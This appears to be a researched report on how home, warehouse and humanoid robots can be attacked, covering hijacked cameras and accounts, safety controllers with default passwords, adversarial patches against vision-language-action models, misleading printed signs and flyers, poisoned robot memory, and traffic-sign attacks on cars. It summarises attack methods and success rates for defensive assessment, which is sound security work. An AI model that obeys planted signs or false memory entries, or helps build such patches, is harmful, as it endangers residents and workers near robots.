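Someone who can open the video feed from a home robot can learn the household's routine without ever entering the home. They can see which counter the robot clears first, when the kitchen is empty and where people leave their keys. They can watch for weeks without the risk of being caught beside the robot. But access to the video doesn't let them put a sign on the counter to deceive the robot, and an intruder whose access goes beyond the video usually has easier ways to misuse a robot than deceiving it.

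### Watching, altering images and commanding

The camera turns a scene $s$ into an image $x$, and the robot's model turns the image and an instruction $c$ into an action $a$:

$$x = C(s), \qquad a = \pi(x, c).$$

A remote intruder could gain three separate powers over this process: watching (reading $x$), altering images (replacing $x$ with a false image before it reaches the model), and commanding (choosing $c$ or $a$). Printed signs and patches work by changing $s$, which usually requires someone to be in the room.

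An intruder who wants a home robot to throw away a passport can steer the arm directly if they control the motors. If they only have the owner's account, they can tell the robot to put the passport in the bin, and the model will carry out the order as well as it would any other. Fooling the robot's vision is much less reliable. In the TRAP trials, a patch made a robot pick up a knife in 5 of 15 attempts, but anyone able to give that robot instructions could have told it to pick up the knife.

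A false image could help an intruder who can already command the robot, because the planner might refuse a harmful request or a safety filter might block the movement. If the filter forbids handing over a hot pan, the intruder could order the handover and also make the pan look cold. This combination makes sense only for someone limited to what the owner's account allows. An intruder with root access, meaning complete control of a computer's software, could switch off a filter that runs on that computer.

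Remote intruders also gain little from the deniability that might tempt a household member to use a sign, because commands sent from a stolen account are logged under the account holder's name.

It is harder for an attacker to gain control of the images without also gaining control of the robot, but wall-mounted cameras in a warehouse could make this possible. NVIDIA's forklift design uses cameras around the loading area to help determine when to mute the forklift's onboard safety functions. An intruder who controlled only those cameras could replay old footage of an empty bay while a worker walked into it. A monitor that looks for blocked lenses and unfamiliar images might miss this because the footage would look normal. The system would need to verify where each image came from and when the camera took it.

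Altering images also avoids most of the difficulties of printing a patch, because the pattern doesn't fade, blur or turn away from the camera. An intruder could give each camera its own pattern, as Xu and colleagues did in simulation. The intruder would still need a suitable model to design the pattern on.

An intruder who can only watch has none of these options, so to mislead the robot they need some other way to change what is in front of it.

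### Six cases of remote access

In most of the recent cases, an intruder who could watch could also command the robot.

A researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark vacuum cleaners and found that a digital certificate from one could send commands to the other. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), this gave control of the second vacuum and, on models with the hardware, access to its live camera, home map and Wi-Fi password. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that the researcher also monitored one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, with 673,816 of those devices giving responses that indicated support for remote commands. These counts show the attack's possible reach, since the researcher demonstrated it on only two machines and cautioned that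 the number of vulnerable devices was hard to estimate.

*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) described the flaw as unpatched on 17 July, four months after the researcher reported it. The researcher recorded a fix three days later. SharkNinja, the maker, changed its cloud service, so owners didn't have to install anything.

The owner of a new DJI Romo robot vacuum wanted to drive it with a video game controller. *Thought for the week*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes how the owner used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then accepted the owner's credentials for about 7,000 other vacuums in more than 20 countries. IAPP describes streaming data and viewing live cameras, whereas *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier, 2026) says that the owner controlled all 7,000. Access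 to live video doesn't establish that anyone drove a stranger's vacuum, so the evidence here is stronger for remote viewing than for remote control. DJI said in February 2026 that it had patched the flaw.

Ecovacs vacuums are the only case in this group with known malicious use. Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed in 2024 that an attacker could hijack the company's home robots over Bluetooth and turn on their cameras and microphones. That year, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities and shouted abuse through the speakers. They wanted to frighten people and needed only the speakers to do it. Ecovacs promised owners of one affected model a security update.

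Security researcher Olivier Laflamme found a way to gain root access to the computer that runs the movement, cameras and speakers of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, but the attack required someone nearby. The robot accepted the first setup messages from anyone within Bluetooth range. Later steps needed a secret key specific to that robot, which Unitree's cloud service gave to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

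Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. After that, an attacker using this route needed either an account linked to the target or a key they already had, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists the robot's own software as vulnerable through version 1.5.2. Laflamme says Unitree released a newer version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it. The G1 had a similar problem a year earlier. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw in two of the company's humanoids and two of its four-legged robots that also gave attackers full control and let the attack spread between machines.

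Eiliko is a talking robot toy made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active robot. Azdoufal also rewrote the memory of a reporter's robot, which then called the reporter by the wrong name, falsely said that both of their parents were dead and argued that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car. The company didn't answer questions about the exposure.

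Commanding a home robot by changing its memory could matter a great deal. A note on the fridge affects the planner only while the camera can see it, and anyone in the kitchen can take it down. A false entry in the planner's memory, such as a rule that blue bottles are rubbish, could affect every later task, and nobody in the room would see it. Eiliko has no arms, so the experiment shows only that changing its memory can alter its speech.

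Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. The first let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi view its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The second let an intruder join a live session unnoticed, and the third let an intruder disconnect the real operator and keep them out. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published the advisory on 27 July 2026.

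| Robot | Where the intruder could be | Watching | Commanding | Demonstrated on | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums | Anywhere with internet access | Yes, on models with a camera | Yes | Two vacuums the researcher had bought | July 2026, in the cloud |
| DJI Romo | Anywhere with internet access | Yes | Accounts differ | Data from about 7,000 vacuums | DJI says February 2026 |
| Ecovacs home robots | Bluetooth range in the 2024 research | Yes, and listening | Yes | Several models; also real homes | Update promised for one model |
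| Unitree G1 | Bluetooth range | Yes | Yes | Two robots in one room | Cloud check July 2026; software fix unconfirmed |
| Energize Lab's Eiliko | Anywhere with internet access | Conversations, some stored photos and audio | Memory and speech | One reporter's robot altered | Unknown |
| Vision 60 | On the robot's own Wi-Fi | Yes | Yes, including the emergency stop | Number not published | None reported |

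No account describes an intruder feeding false images to a robot. An intruder with root access to the computer that handles a robot's cameras might well be able to, but would already control its movement too.

The cases may overstate how often attackers who can watch through a robot's camera can also control the robot. Researchers who take over a robot have a more newsworthy result than those who only gain access to its video, and a leak of video alone might be reported as a privacy breach rather than a robot hack. People with authorized access to the video, such as the remote operators of home humanoids, can also misuse what they see.

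### Safety controllers with a network password

The safety-rated scanner on a warehouse vehicle measures distance, so signs don't affect it. An intruder may still be able to reach it because it sends its signals to a controller that may be connected to the vehicle's network.

GCVE (2020), a public catalogue of software flaws, describes flaws in the MiR100 and MiR200, two wheeled robots that carry goods. The robots created their own Wi-Fi network, and the maker had printed its default name and password in user guides. A related GCVE record describes default logins that let an attacker control the robot through its ordinary interface. The most serious of these records concerns the safety controller, whose default password allowed an intruder to load a program that disabled the emergency stop for objects too close to the robot.

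Navigation would have kept working normally, so staff might have noticed nothing until the robot failed to stop for someone. An intruder who wanted to injure a worker would have had no reason to hide that worker from a VLM. These old records cover specific software versions and aren't evidence about MiR's current vehicles. But a warehouse that relies on a scanner to limit the harm from perception errors should also check who can change the scanner's settings over the network.

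### Robot flaws in general

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the group's first analysis, 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby. Only 8 described flaws that required touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run software on the machine.

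Most of these records don't concern robots specifically. Of the 255 that do, an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have fixes that the maker never announced. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety.

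The database counts flaws that people have found and published, so it can't show what share of robots is vulnerable. A single record may cover one rare machine or hundreds of thousands of vacuums. The database also can't show that network attacks are more likely than misleading signs, because researchers seldom report models that obey such signs as flaws in a particular product. VicOne, a security company, helped to build the database. On CTFtime, a website that lists hacking events, the group describes its robot hacking village as the work of researchers from VicOne's laboratory. VicOne has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these risks, but the database is open, so outsiders can check it.

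Finding such flaws has also become easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an AI agent called CAI the product names of a robotic lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps the wearer walk). With human operators guiding it, the agent helped identify 38 flaws in about seven hours, and the researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33. Starting from one lawnmower, the researchers reached the maker's server, saw 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

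The comparison of times is rough, because the researchers say the durations are approximate and didn't come from controlled measurements. Most of the team also work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came from reading the app's code and weren't demonstrated. An outside human team assessed only one of the same products and got similar results in about five hours, which suggests that some of these robots were easy targets for a skilled person too.

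IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a contributor to the study, reports that the flaws are the same kinds the company found in robots in 2017, but that attackers no longer need years of training to find them. The DJI owner's experience with a coding assistant fits that explanation. The makers' responses have improved less. The team contacted all three companies, and the exoskeleton's maker replied that it wasn't accepting reports of this kind.

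AI assistance makes poorly secured robots easier to take over. This probably makes remote attacks on perception less attractive, because an intruder who controls a robot can give it orders directly. Deceiving the cameras is worthwhile mainly when the maker has secured the controls well but an intruder can still get video from the robot or from another camera in the building.

The lawnmower study also reports an outside connection to the maker's server that had lasted 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. This could be a sign that people watch robots for long periods without owners knowing, but the study doesn't identify who was connected, and it could have been someone entitled to the data.

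### What a few seconds of observation can add

Wang and colleagues' study of patch attacks under partial observability, accepted by a journal in May 2026, comes closest to measuring how much watching helps an attacker. The attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of the robot's task, designs one patch from them, and leaves it in the scene for the rest of the task. Earlier patch designers usually optimised a pattern over the whole task.

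The method first finds the part of the image that matters most to the model's reading of the instruction, and puts the patch there. It then adjusts the pattern using a loss with two parts. The first draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. The second compares 100 possible directions of movement, picks the one that would bend the arm's path most sharply, and pushes the model towards it.

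The table shows the share of simulated tasks that OpenVLA failed with the patch in view. The columns are the four families of LIBERO tasks, with 1,000 runs in each family.

| Frames observed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

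On the Spatial tasks, the failure rate more than doubled when the attacker observed 40 frames instead of 10. On the Object tasks, 10 frames were enough for the patch to cause failure in most runs. Watching beyond 30 frames added nothing on average, partly because less of the task was left to disrupt. Longer observation helped the attacker more evenly against a second model, Hume, whose failure rate rose by 15 to 34 percentage points in every task family when the attacker saw 30 frames instead of 10.

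Some of these runs would have failed without a patch, as nearly a quarter did when Han and colleagues tested OpenVLA, so the attack may account for only a modest part of the 33.4%. The study also didn't test an attacker who sees no frames, so it compares a short look with a longer one and can't show how much watching helps compared with printing a patch designed on another robot's tasks.

A stolen video feed would also give an intruder much less than the researchers had. They knew the robot's state and action for every observed frame, could query the model, and used its internal attention maps to place and design the patch. They acknowledge that their method doesn't cover attackers who lack this information. If the robot ran an unmodified public model and the intruder knew the robot's instruction, the intruder could recover some of this information by running the stolen frames through their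 own copy. If the model were private, the intruder would have to rely on a surrogate model, and the results might not carry over to the robot's.

Time is another obstacle. At an assumed five frames a second, 40 frames would last eight seconds. Designing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on one very powerful graphics processor. The simulator can be paused during the design, but a real robot would keep working. The Spatial tasks last at most 220 steps, or 44 seconds at the assumed rate, so the task would end before anyone could print the patch. A real attacker would have to prepare the patch for the next time the robot did something similar. The simulated tests don't measure whether that would work, because they apply each patch to the rest of the run it came from.

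The physical test is stronger evidence that the pattern can work outside a simulator. The researchers printed the pattern as an 18-centimetre square patch, mounted it on a rigid support facing a fixed overhead camera, and ran two tasks with a real robot arm.

| Task | Task success without the patch | Task success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

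Each figure comes from 50 trials. On the first task, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83% without the patch and from 6% to 24% with it, so chance can't explain the drop. Some of the drop could come from having an unfamiliar board in the workspace, since the comparison was with no patch rather than a blank or random one. The setup also favoured the attacker, because the patch stayed nearly face on to a fixed camera. The robot failed its tasks but didn't perform any specific action an attacker had chosen.

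The team also compressed or blurred the patched images in simulation before the model received them. This lowered the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blur. If an intruder added a pattern like this to the images on a robot's video link, the owner probably couldn't count on the link's compression to spoil it.

For an intruder who doesn't have the robot's model, the camera may be most useful for learning where things are. Someone who has watched the robot clear the same table every evening knows which objects it will handle. A visitor seldom knows this, and it mattered a great deal in the OAPA tests. The intruder can also see whether a sign in the room is legible from the height and angle of the robot's camera.

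### Changing a room from outside it

The most obvious way to change a scene remotely is through a screen, such as a tablet or television in a kitchen or a display board in a warehouse. An attacker could show text when the robot faces the screen and remove it afterwards, so the owner would find no trace of it except in the robot's own images. Watching through the camera would help the attacker time the message, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to obey the message once it saw it. Suppose the camera faces the kitchen tablet for 5% of the evening (an invented figure). A message shown for a moment at random would have about a 5% chance of being in view, while an attacker who was watching could choose a moment when it almost certainly would be.

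However, the intruder would normally have to break into the tablet too in order to control it. If the robot is less secure than the tablet, breaking into the robot is easier. Screens would matter more in a home where the robot has good security but the cheap display beside it doesn't.

Some people, such as advertisers, can put text on a home's television without hacking anything. In 2017, a Burger King television advert ended with a question addressed to Google's home speakers, and many of them answered it. An advertiser could try the same on home robots, using on-screen text. The advert would reach thousands of rooms at once without the advertiser having to watch any of them, but so many people would see it that its source would be obvious.

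An intruder could use other connected devices to change a scene in simpler ways. Through the speaker of a hijacked vacuum, they could give orders to a home robot that accepts them from any voice. If they controlled the lights, they could darken the kitchen to make everything harder to recognise, though they couldn't choose the resulting mistake. In a warehouse, an intruder with access to a label printer could put words on cartons that staff then carry into the robot's view, but printing a wrong barcode would be a simpler way to misdirect the goods.

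A person may also bring the object in without knowing what it does. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration at a security conference in Taiwan in 2026. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to adopt a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. The flyer looked fairly ordinary, but some of its large, bold text was about combat.

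A visitor could have picked up a flyer like that and taken it home. The demonstration doesn't show what would have happened there, because the researchers trained the dog, wrote the flyer and held it in front of the camera themselves. A sender would have to rely on an unwitting resident to leave the flyer where the robot would read it. With access to the camera feed, the sender could see whether that had happened and, if not, send something else.

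An intruder could also use what they had seen to win the resident's trust. A caller who claims to work for the robot's maker, and can describe the kitchen and the plate dropped last night, might persuade someone to put up a "calibration card". The profiles Energize Lab stored would help the intruder choose whom to call. One described a customer as isolated and having difficulty trusting family members, and TechSpot warns that such details could help scammers find and manipulate people. But a resident who trusts the caller enough to put up a card might also read out a login code, which would let the caller command the robot without a card.

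## How closely published experiments match robots in use

Most success rates for attacks on robot perception come from simulators or from laboratory robots running models that anyone can download. None of the experiments described so far put a misleading sign or patch in front of a commercial home or warehouse robot running its maker's own model. The closest test of real products used traffic signs and ordinary cars, and attacks that had worked on research models mostly failed on the cars.

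### Which attacks ran on a real robot

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 attacks recorded up to 15 August 2026, and its appendix labels each by test setting. Twenty-nine corrupt what a camera or other sensor records. Ten use objects or text that the robot perceives correctly but gives too much authority. Eight fall into both groups.

| Label in the survey | Perception (29) | Objects or text in the scene (10) |
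|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 10 | 5 |
| Real robot, alone or with simulation | 8 | 3 |
| Other wording, such as "physical tests" or "physically realizable" | 11 | 2 |

The survey's labels are sometimes wrong. It labels the sorting-table study by Samarakoon and colleagues "real robot", but the researchers showed still photographs to VLMs and did not move a robot arm. It gives a similar label to Steinberg and Gal's work on false warnings, which used transcripts of speech and no physical robot. Other labels understate what researchers did. The survey lists Li and Chen's signs under simulation, although the team also tested them in three real places. It also lists the study by Chang and colleagues there, although that study included a real arm and a toy rabbit. It calls Chen and colleagues' recoloured objects only "physically realizable", although the team ran 100 trials of each task with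 them on a real arm.

An attack correctly labeled "real robot" may still be one that no visitor could carry out. Of the eight perception attacks with that label, four plant a hidden response in the model before anyone installs it, and a fifth uses equipment that interferes with the sensors. Apart from those five and the sorting table, the only attacks left are two printed patches. One made a robot fail all nine attempts, and the other froze an arm during a single task.

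The three "real robot" entries for objects and text are Samarakoon and colleagues, Steinberg and Gal, and another experiment with a planted response. None shows a stranger's sign changing what a physical robot did. Better evidence of this comes from the small car that Burbano and colleagues drove along university corridors, but that entry is labeled "simulation / physical scenes".

Liu and colleagues propose a clearer scale for future tests. The first level is a standard simulator, the second adds real sensing, and the third is a real robot acting on what it sees. On this scale, the sorting table reaches the second level and TRAP, the patch that made an arm pick up a knife, reaches the third. The survey has gaps; for example, it leaves out the 2024 study of patches against OpenVLA by Wang, Han and colleagues.

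### What the attacker is assumed to have

In their review, Gong and colleagues list seven visual attacks on robot models and how much access to the system each assumes. They class three as white-box, two as black-box and two as needing no access.

Those last two categories, black-box and no access, are less reliable than they look. The review defines black-box access as using inputs and outputs, for example through queries. It codes the patch that Lu, Yu and colleagues designed on OpenVLA as black-box, but they sent the target no queries and relied on a surrogate's full weights. It codes CHAI, the method behind the signs for the small car, as needing no access, although CHAI queries the target repeatedly and uses the developer's standing instructions. Someone who used these codes to judge which attack a visitor could manage would rank CHAI as easier, even though it is the only one of the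 two that requires the target's answers at the design stage.

Researchers also tend to attack the models they can get. Gong and colleagues list eight representative VLAs, of which five are public, one is partly public and two are closed. The public ones include OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and RDT, which researchers repeatedly use in patch experiments. The closed ones include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

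Older research on machine vision also tends to use white-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on camera-based vision, many aimed at driving systems. The attacker has the model's weights in 20 of them. The survey classes 14 of the 29 as physical, but for four of those the only data source it names is a driving simulator or game engine.

### Experiments beside robots in use

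The table sets four of the experiments beside three robots that people have bought or deployed.

| Study or robot | Model | Cameras | Task | What the attacker knows | What comes into view | Independent stop | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Three general VLMs | One still photograph | Sort plastic food | Nothing about the model | Readable note at a fixed spot | No robot moved | Item and basket chosen |
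| Burbano and colleagues (small car) | GPT-4o or InternVL | Camera on the car | Stop for an obstacle | The model's answers and its standing instructions | Printed sign on or beside the obstacle | Not tested | Command given |
| Huang and colleagues (TRAP) | GraspVLA | Two fixed cameras | Pick up a carrot | Full weights | Uncovered patch on the table | Not tested | Robot picks up a knife |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues (OAPA) | FastWAM and four others, simulated | One fixed, one on the wrist | Handle objects on a table | A surrogate's weights and exact object positions | Flat patch near the right object | Not tested | Task success rate |
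| Warehouse vehicle in a shared aisle | Seldom disclosed | Laser scanner, sometimes cameras | Carry goods | Perhaps its route | Whatever it drives past | Scanner and rated brakes | No attack result known |
| Digit 4 | Undisclosed | Onboard cameras and other sensors | Carry bins and totes | Perhaps its site and job | Whatever is visible past the barrier | Barrier and onboard safety controller | No attack result known |
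| Home humanoid | VLA in some designs | Mainly cameras | Household chores | Its brand, perhaps its routine | The same rooms every day | Off switch; the rest mostly undisclosed | No attack result known |

The experiments leave out the scanner that would protect a worker in a warehouse aisle, so they provide little evidence about collisions there. The omission is more realistic for a home, because a laboratory arm with cameras and no separate heat or chemical sensor has much the same blind spots as a robot clearing a kitchen.

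Some of the other differences make the experiments overstate the risk to robots in use. The researchers chose where the patch went, kept it uncovered and knew which object the robot would handle. Other differences make the experiments understate the risk. A laboratory trial usually ends after one short task, while a card with a patch on it could stay in view on a kitchen counter for a week. If a maker installs the same model in every robot it sells, a patch that works on one may also work on thousands of others, and a test on a single arm can't measure that.

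These four studies also measured outcomes such as wrong commands and failed tasks. These can lead to a broken bowl or an injury, but none of the studies measured how often they would.

### Traffic signs on cars that people can buy

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. Each car uses a camera to recognise stop signs, speed limit signs or both, and displays them to the driver. The paper was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

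Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, all of which had already fooled research models not used to design the patch. The code had not been released, so they rebuilt the attacks with the original teams' advice. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to design them. They then designed each attack using two public detectors, printed the results and drove towards them at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

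The four cars had five recognition functions between them, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. The researchers tested each function with three attack methods and two public detectors, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations and displayed it every time in the other 28. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of runs, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved between research models.

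The average doesn't show how much the risk varied between cars. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, where two of the six stop-sign patches worked reliably. None worked on the other cars. One of the two successful patches came from a method with a reported success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar research models, so a poor laboratory result didn't mean the product was safe. The method with the highest laboratory success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

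Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success in any one combination, since a patch that worked half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 84 failures together make a high overall success rate very unlikely. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is too confident, because it counts all the sales of five brands and the team tested only one model from each of four.

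An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports more success for attackers, with altered signs consistently fooling a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The two studies' results are compatible because one product can be vulnerable while most others resist, and an attacker who owns the vulnerable car can find out that it is.

### Why remembering a sign changes the odds

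Part of the gap between research models and cars may come from what the car does after it recognises something. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because they had stored its type and position and cleared the record only after passing the spot.

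Suppose the car gets $m$ separate chances to recognise a sign, and a patch misleads the detector with probability $x$ on each. To hide a real sign, the patch must work every time. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1 - (1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding an object succeeds about 3% of the time and inventing one succeeds about 97% of the time. An experimenter who averaged over all camera images would report 50% for both.

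The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to printed patches, which they tested outdoors against the same models used to design them. The calculation reduced one method's success rate at hiding a stop sign from 56.8% to 6.6%, and another's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The second method's designers had also made false signs, which had a calculated success rate of 87.6%.

Both formulas exaggerate the difference by treating the chances as independent. If a patch either fools the detector throughout the approach or never does, hiding an object and inventing one are equally likely. The cars' results also don't fully fit the explanation. The car without this memory resisted all six stop-sign patches, and the car that missed the stop sign had it, so the makers' detectors must differ in other ways that matter.

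### From cars to robots

An attack's success rate on research models is a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular robot. A buyer can't simply reduce the published rate by a standard factor, because the patches failed completely on most of the cars' functions and worked completely on one.

The effect of memory should carry over to robots that keep a map of what they have seen. A patch that works only from some angles is unlikely to hide a pallet from such a robot, which needs to detect the pallet only once to record it. The map also makes a false obstacle easier to plant, because one false detection may be enough for the robot to treat an aisle as blocked. Memory protects people less well than pallets, since a recorded position is out of date as soon as the person moves. It does not protect a robot arm whose model chooses each movement from the latest image.

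Other parts of the car results don't transfer to robots. The cars' detectors recognise a small set of signs and can't follow a written sentence, so their resistance to patches doesn't show whether a robot would resist printed instructions. In the corridor tests, signs often changed the commands issued by general VLMs that also run in commercial services, and designing the signs didn't require the models' weights.

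Patches might also transfer better between robots than they did to cars. Many robot models start as one of a few public VLMs, and Pang and colleagues found that patches designed on the correct ancestor sometimes worked on its descendants. The makers of the four cars haven't published their detectors' ancestry, so outsiders can't tell how closely those detectors resembled the two public ones.

The car study also measured only which sign the dashboard showed the driver, not whether the car braked, so it provides no evidence about the steps between a misreading and harm.

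### Whether researchers assume too capable an attacker

Critics of this research argue that the attackers it assumes are rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. A white-box attack needs both the model and a way to give it inputs, and only 4.1% described a system where a third party had both. The share rose to 34.6% when the third party only needed a way to give the model inputs.

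They also asked how many inputs an outsider could submit.

| Inputs allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | About 16% |

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of inputs that query-based attacks need with the limits that survey respondents reported for their systems, though some respondents didn't answer. Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and few respondents set a limit in that range. Each patch that Han and colleagues designed for robots took 204,800 queries, which at most about 17% of the respondents' systems would allow.

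These respondents worked in fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and car making, so their answers can't be read as figures for robots. A robot differs because anyone in the room can give its model an input by holding something up, and can see how the robot moves but not the numbers the model produces. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents described a similar setup, where outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or its training data. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attacks under such conditions, which robot studies have also rarely examined.

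A second criticism, from Apruzzese and colleagues in universities and industry, is that "Real attackers don't compute gradients", meaning that attackers don't calculate how each part of an input affects the model. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify a single attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which also concerns software that watches networks for intruders, adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. It argues that most defences against sophisticated attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

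Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People have used similarly simple methods against robots in public, including cones and tarpaulins.

The argument from network security is weaker for robots because network traffic has to follow strict formats, which limit what an attacker can change, while a person can print any picture. Crude methods are also of little use to an attacker who wants a robot to do something specific, such as carry a tote to the wrong table.

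Defenders of worst-case testing reply that a product has to resist attacks nobody has tried yet. Their best example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and circumvented seven. Some defences had only made the usual attack calculation fail, so the model looked robust until someone attacked it another way. The weak defences would have passed if the testers had tried only the attacks then in use.

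*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could follow the same strategy less efficiently by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. This is true in principle, but the inefficiency matters a great deal when every trial means showing a robot another sheet of paper.

Capable AI strengthens the defenders' case. An assistant that can write and debug code could set up the patch-design software for someone who couldn't write it alone, much as one helped the owner of the DJI vacuum. None of the robot experiments described so far tested a beginner with such help, but a shortage of skilled attackers is still a poor reason for confidence. Lack of access remains a real obstacle even with an assistant, which can't provide a private model's weights or place a patch beside the right bowl.

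Much of the disagreement comes from using one experiment to judge both whether a model has a weakness and whether a visitor could exploit it. A successful white-box attack shows only that the weakness exists, which lets the maker start repairing it before selling thousands of robots. A maker with money for only one kind of test should probably begin with printed instructions and unoptimised patterns, because these need the least preparation and the critics' objection about gradients doesn't apply to them. White-box tests are more urgent if the robot runs an unmodified public model.

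### What a lack of reported incidents can show

There appears to be no public case of someone harming a household or a warehouse by misleading a robot's model with a sign or patch. That could mean nobody tries, attempts fail, or successful attempts go unrecognised.

An invented example shows how easily cases could stay hidden. Suppose ten attacks succeed in a year. Each has a 20% chance that the owner recognises it as an attack, and a recognised attack has a 25% chance of becoming public. The chance that any one reaches the public is then 5%, and the chance that none of the ten does is

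$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

Both percentages could be lower for robots. Gong and colleagues warn that the records needed to trace a failure, such as logs of what the robot perceived and which version of the model it ran, may be incomplete, inaccessible or too private to share. Owners may also be unaware of known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues reported the vulnerable stop-sign function to the car's maker but agreed not to identify the car, so its owners can't learn from the paper that their car has the function.

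The number of possible targets also matters. A year without incidents among a few hundred suitable robots would be very little help in predicting how many incidents to expect in a year with a million of them.

A lack of reported attacks is more informative if someone has looked for them. If a company examined the camera images from 3,000 unexplained stops and found no misleading signs, it could say with 95% confidence that such signs caused fewer than about one in 1,000 unexplained stops. This assumes that the stops were a fair sample and that the reviewers would have recognised a misleading sign. The company still wouldn't know how well its robots would resist an attack, because it would have measured only how often people had attacked them.
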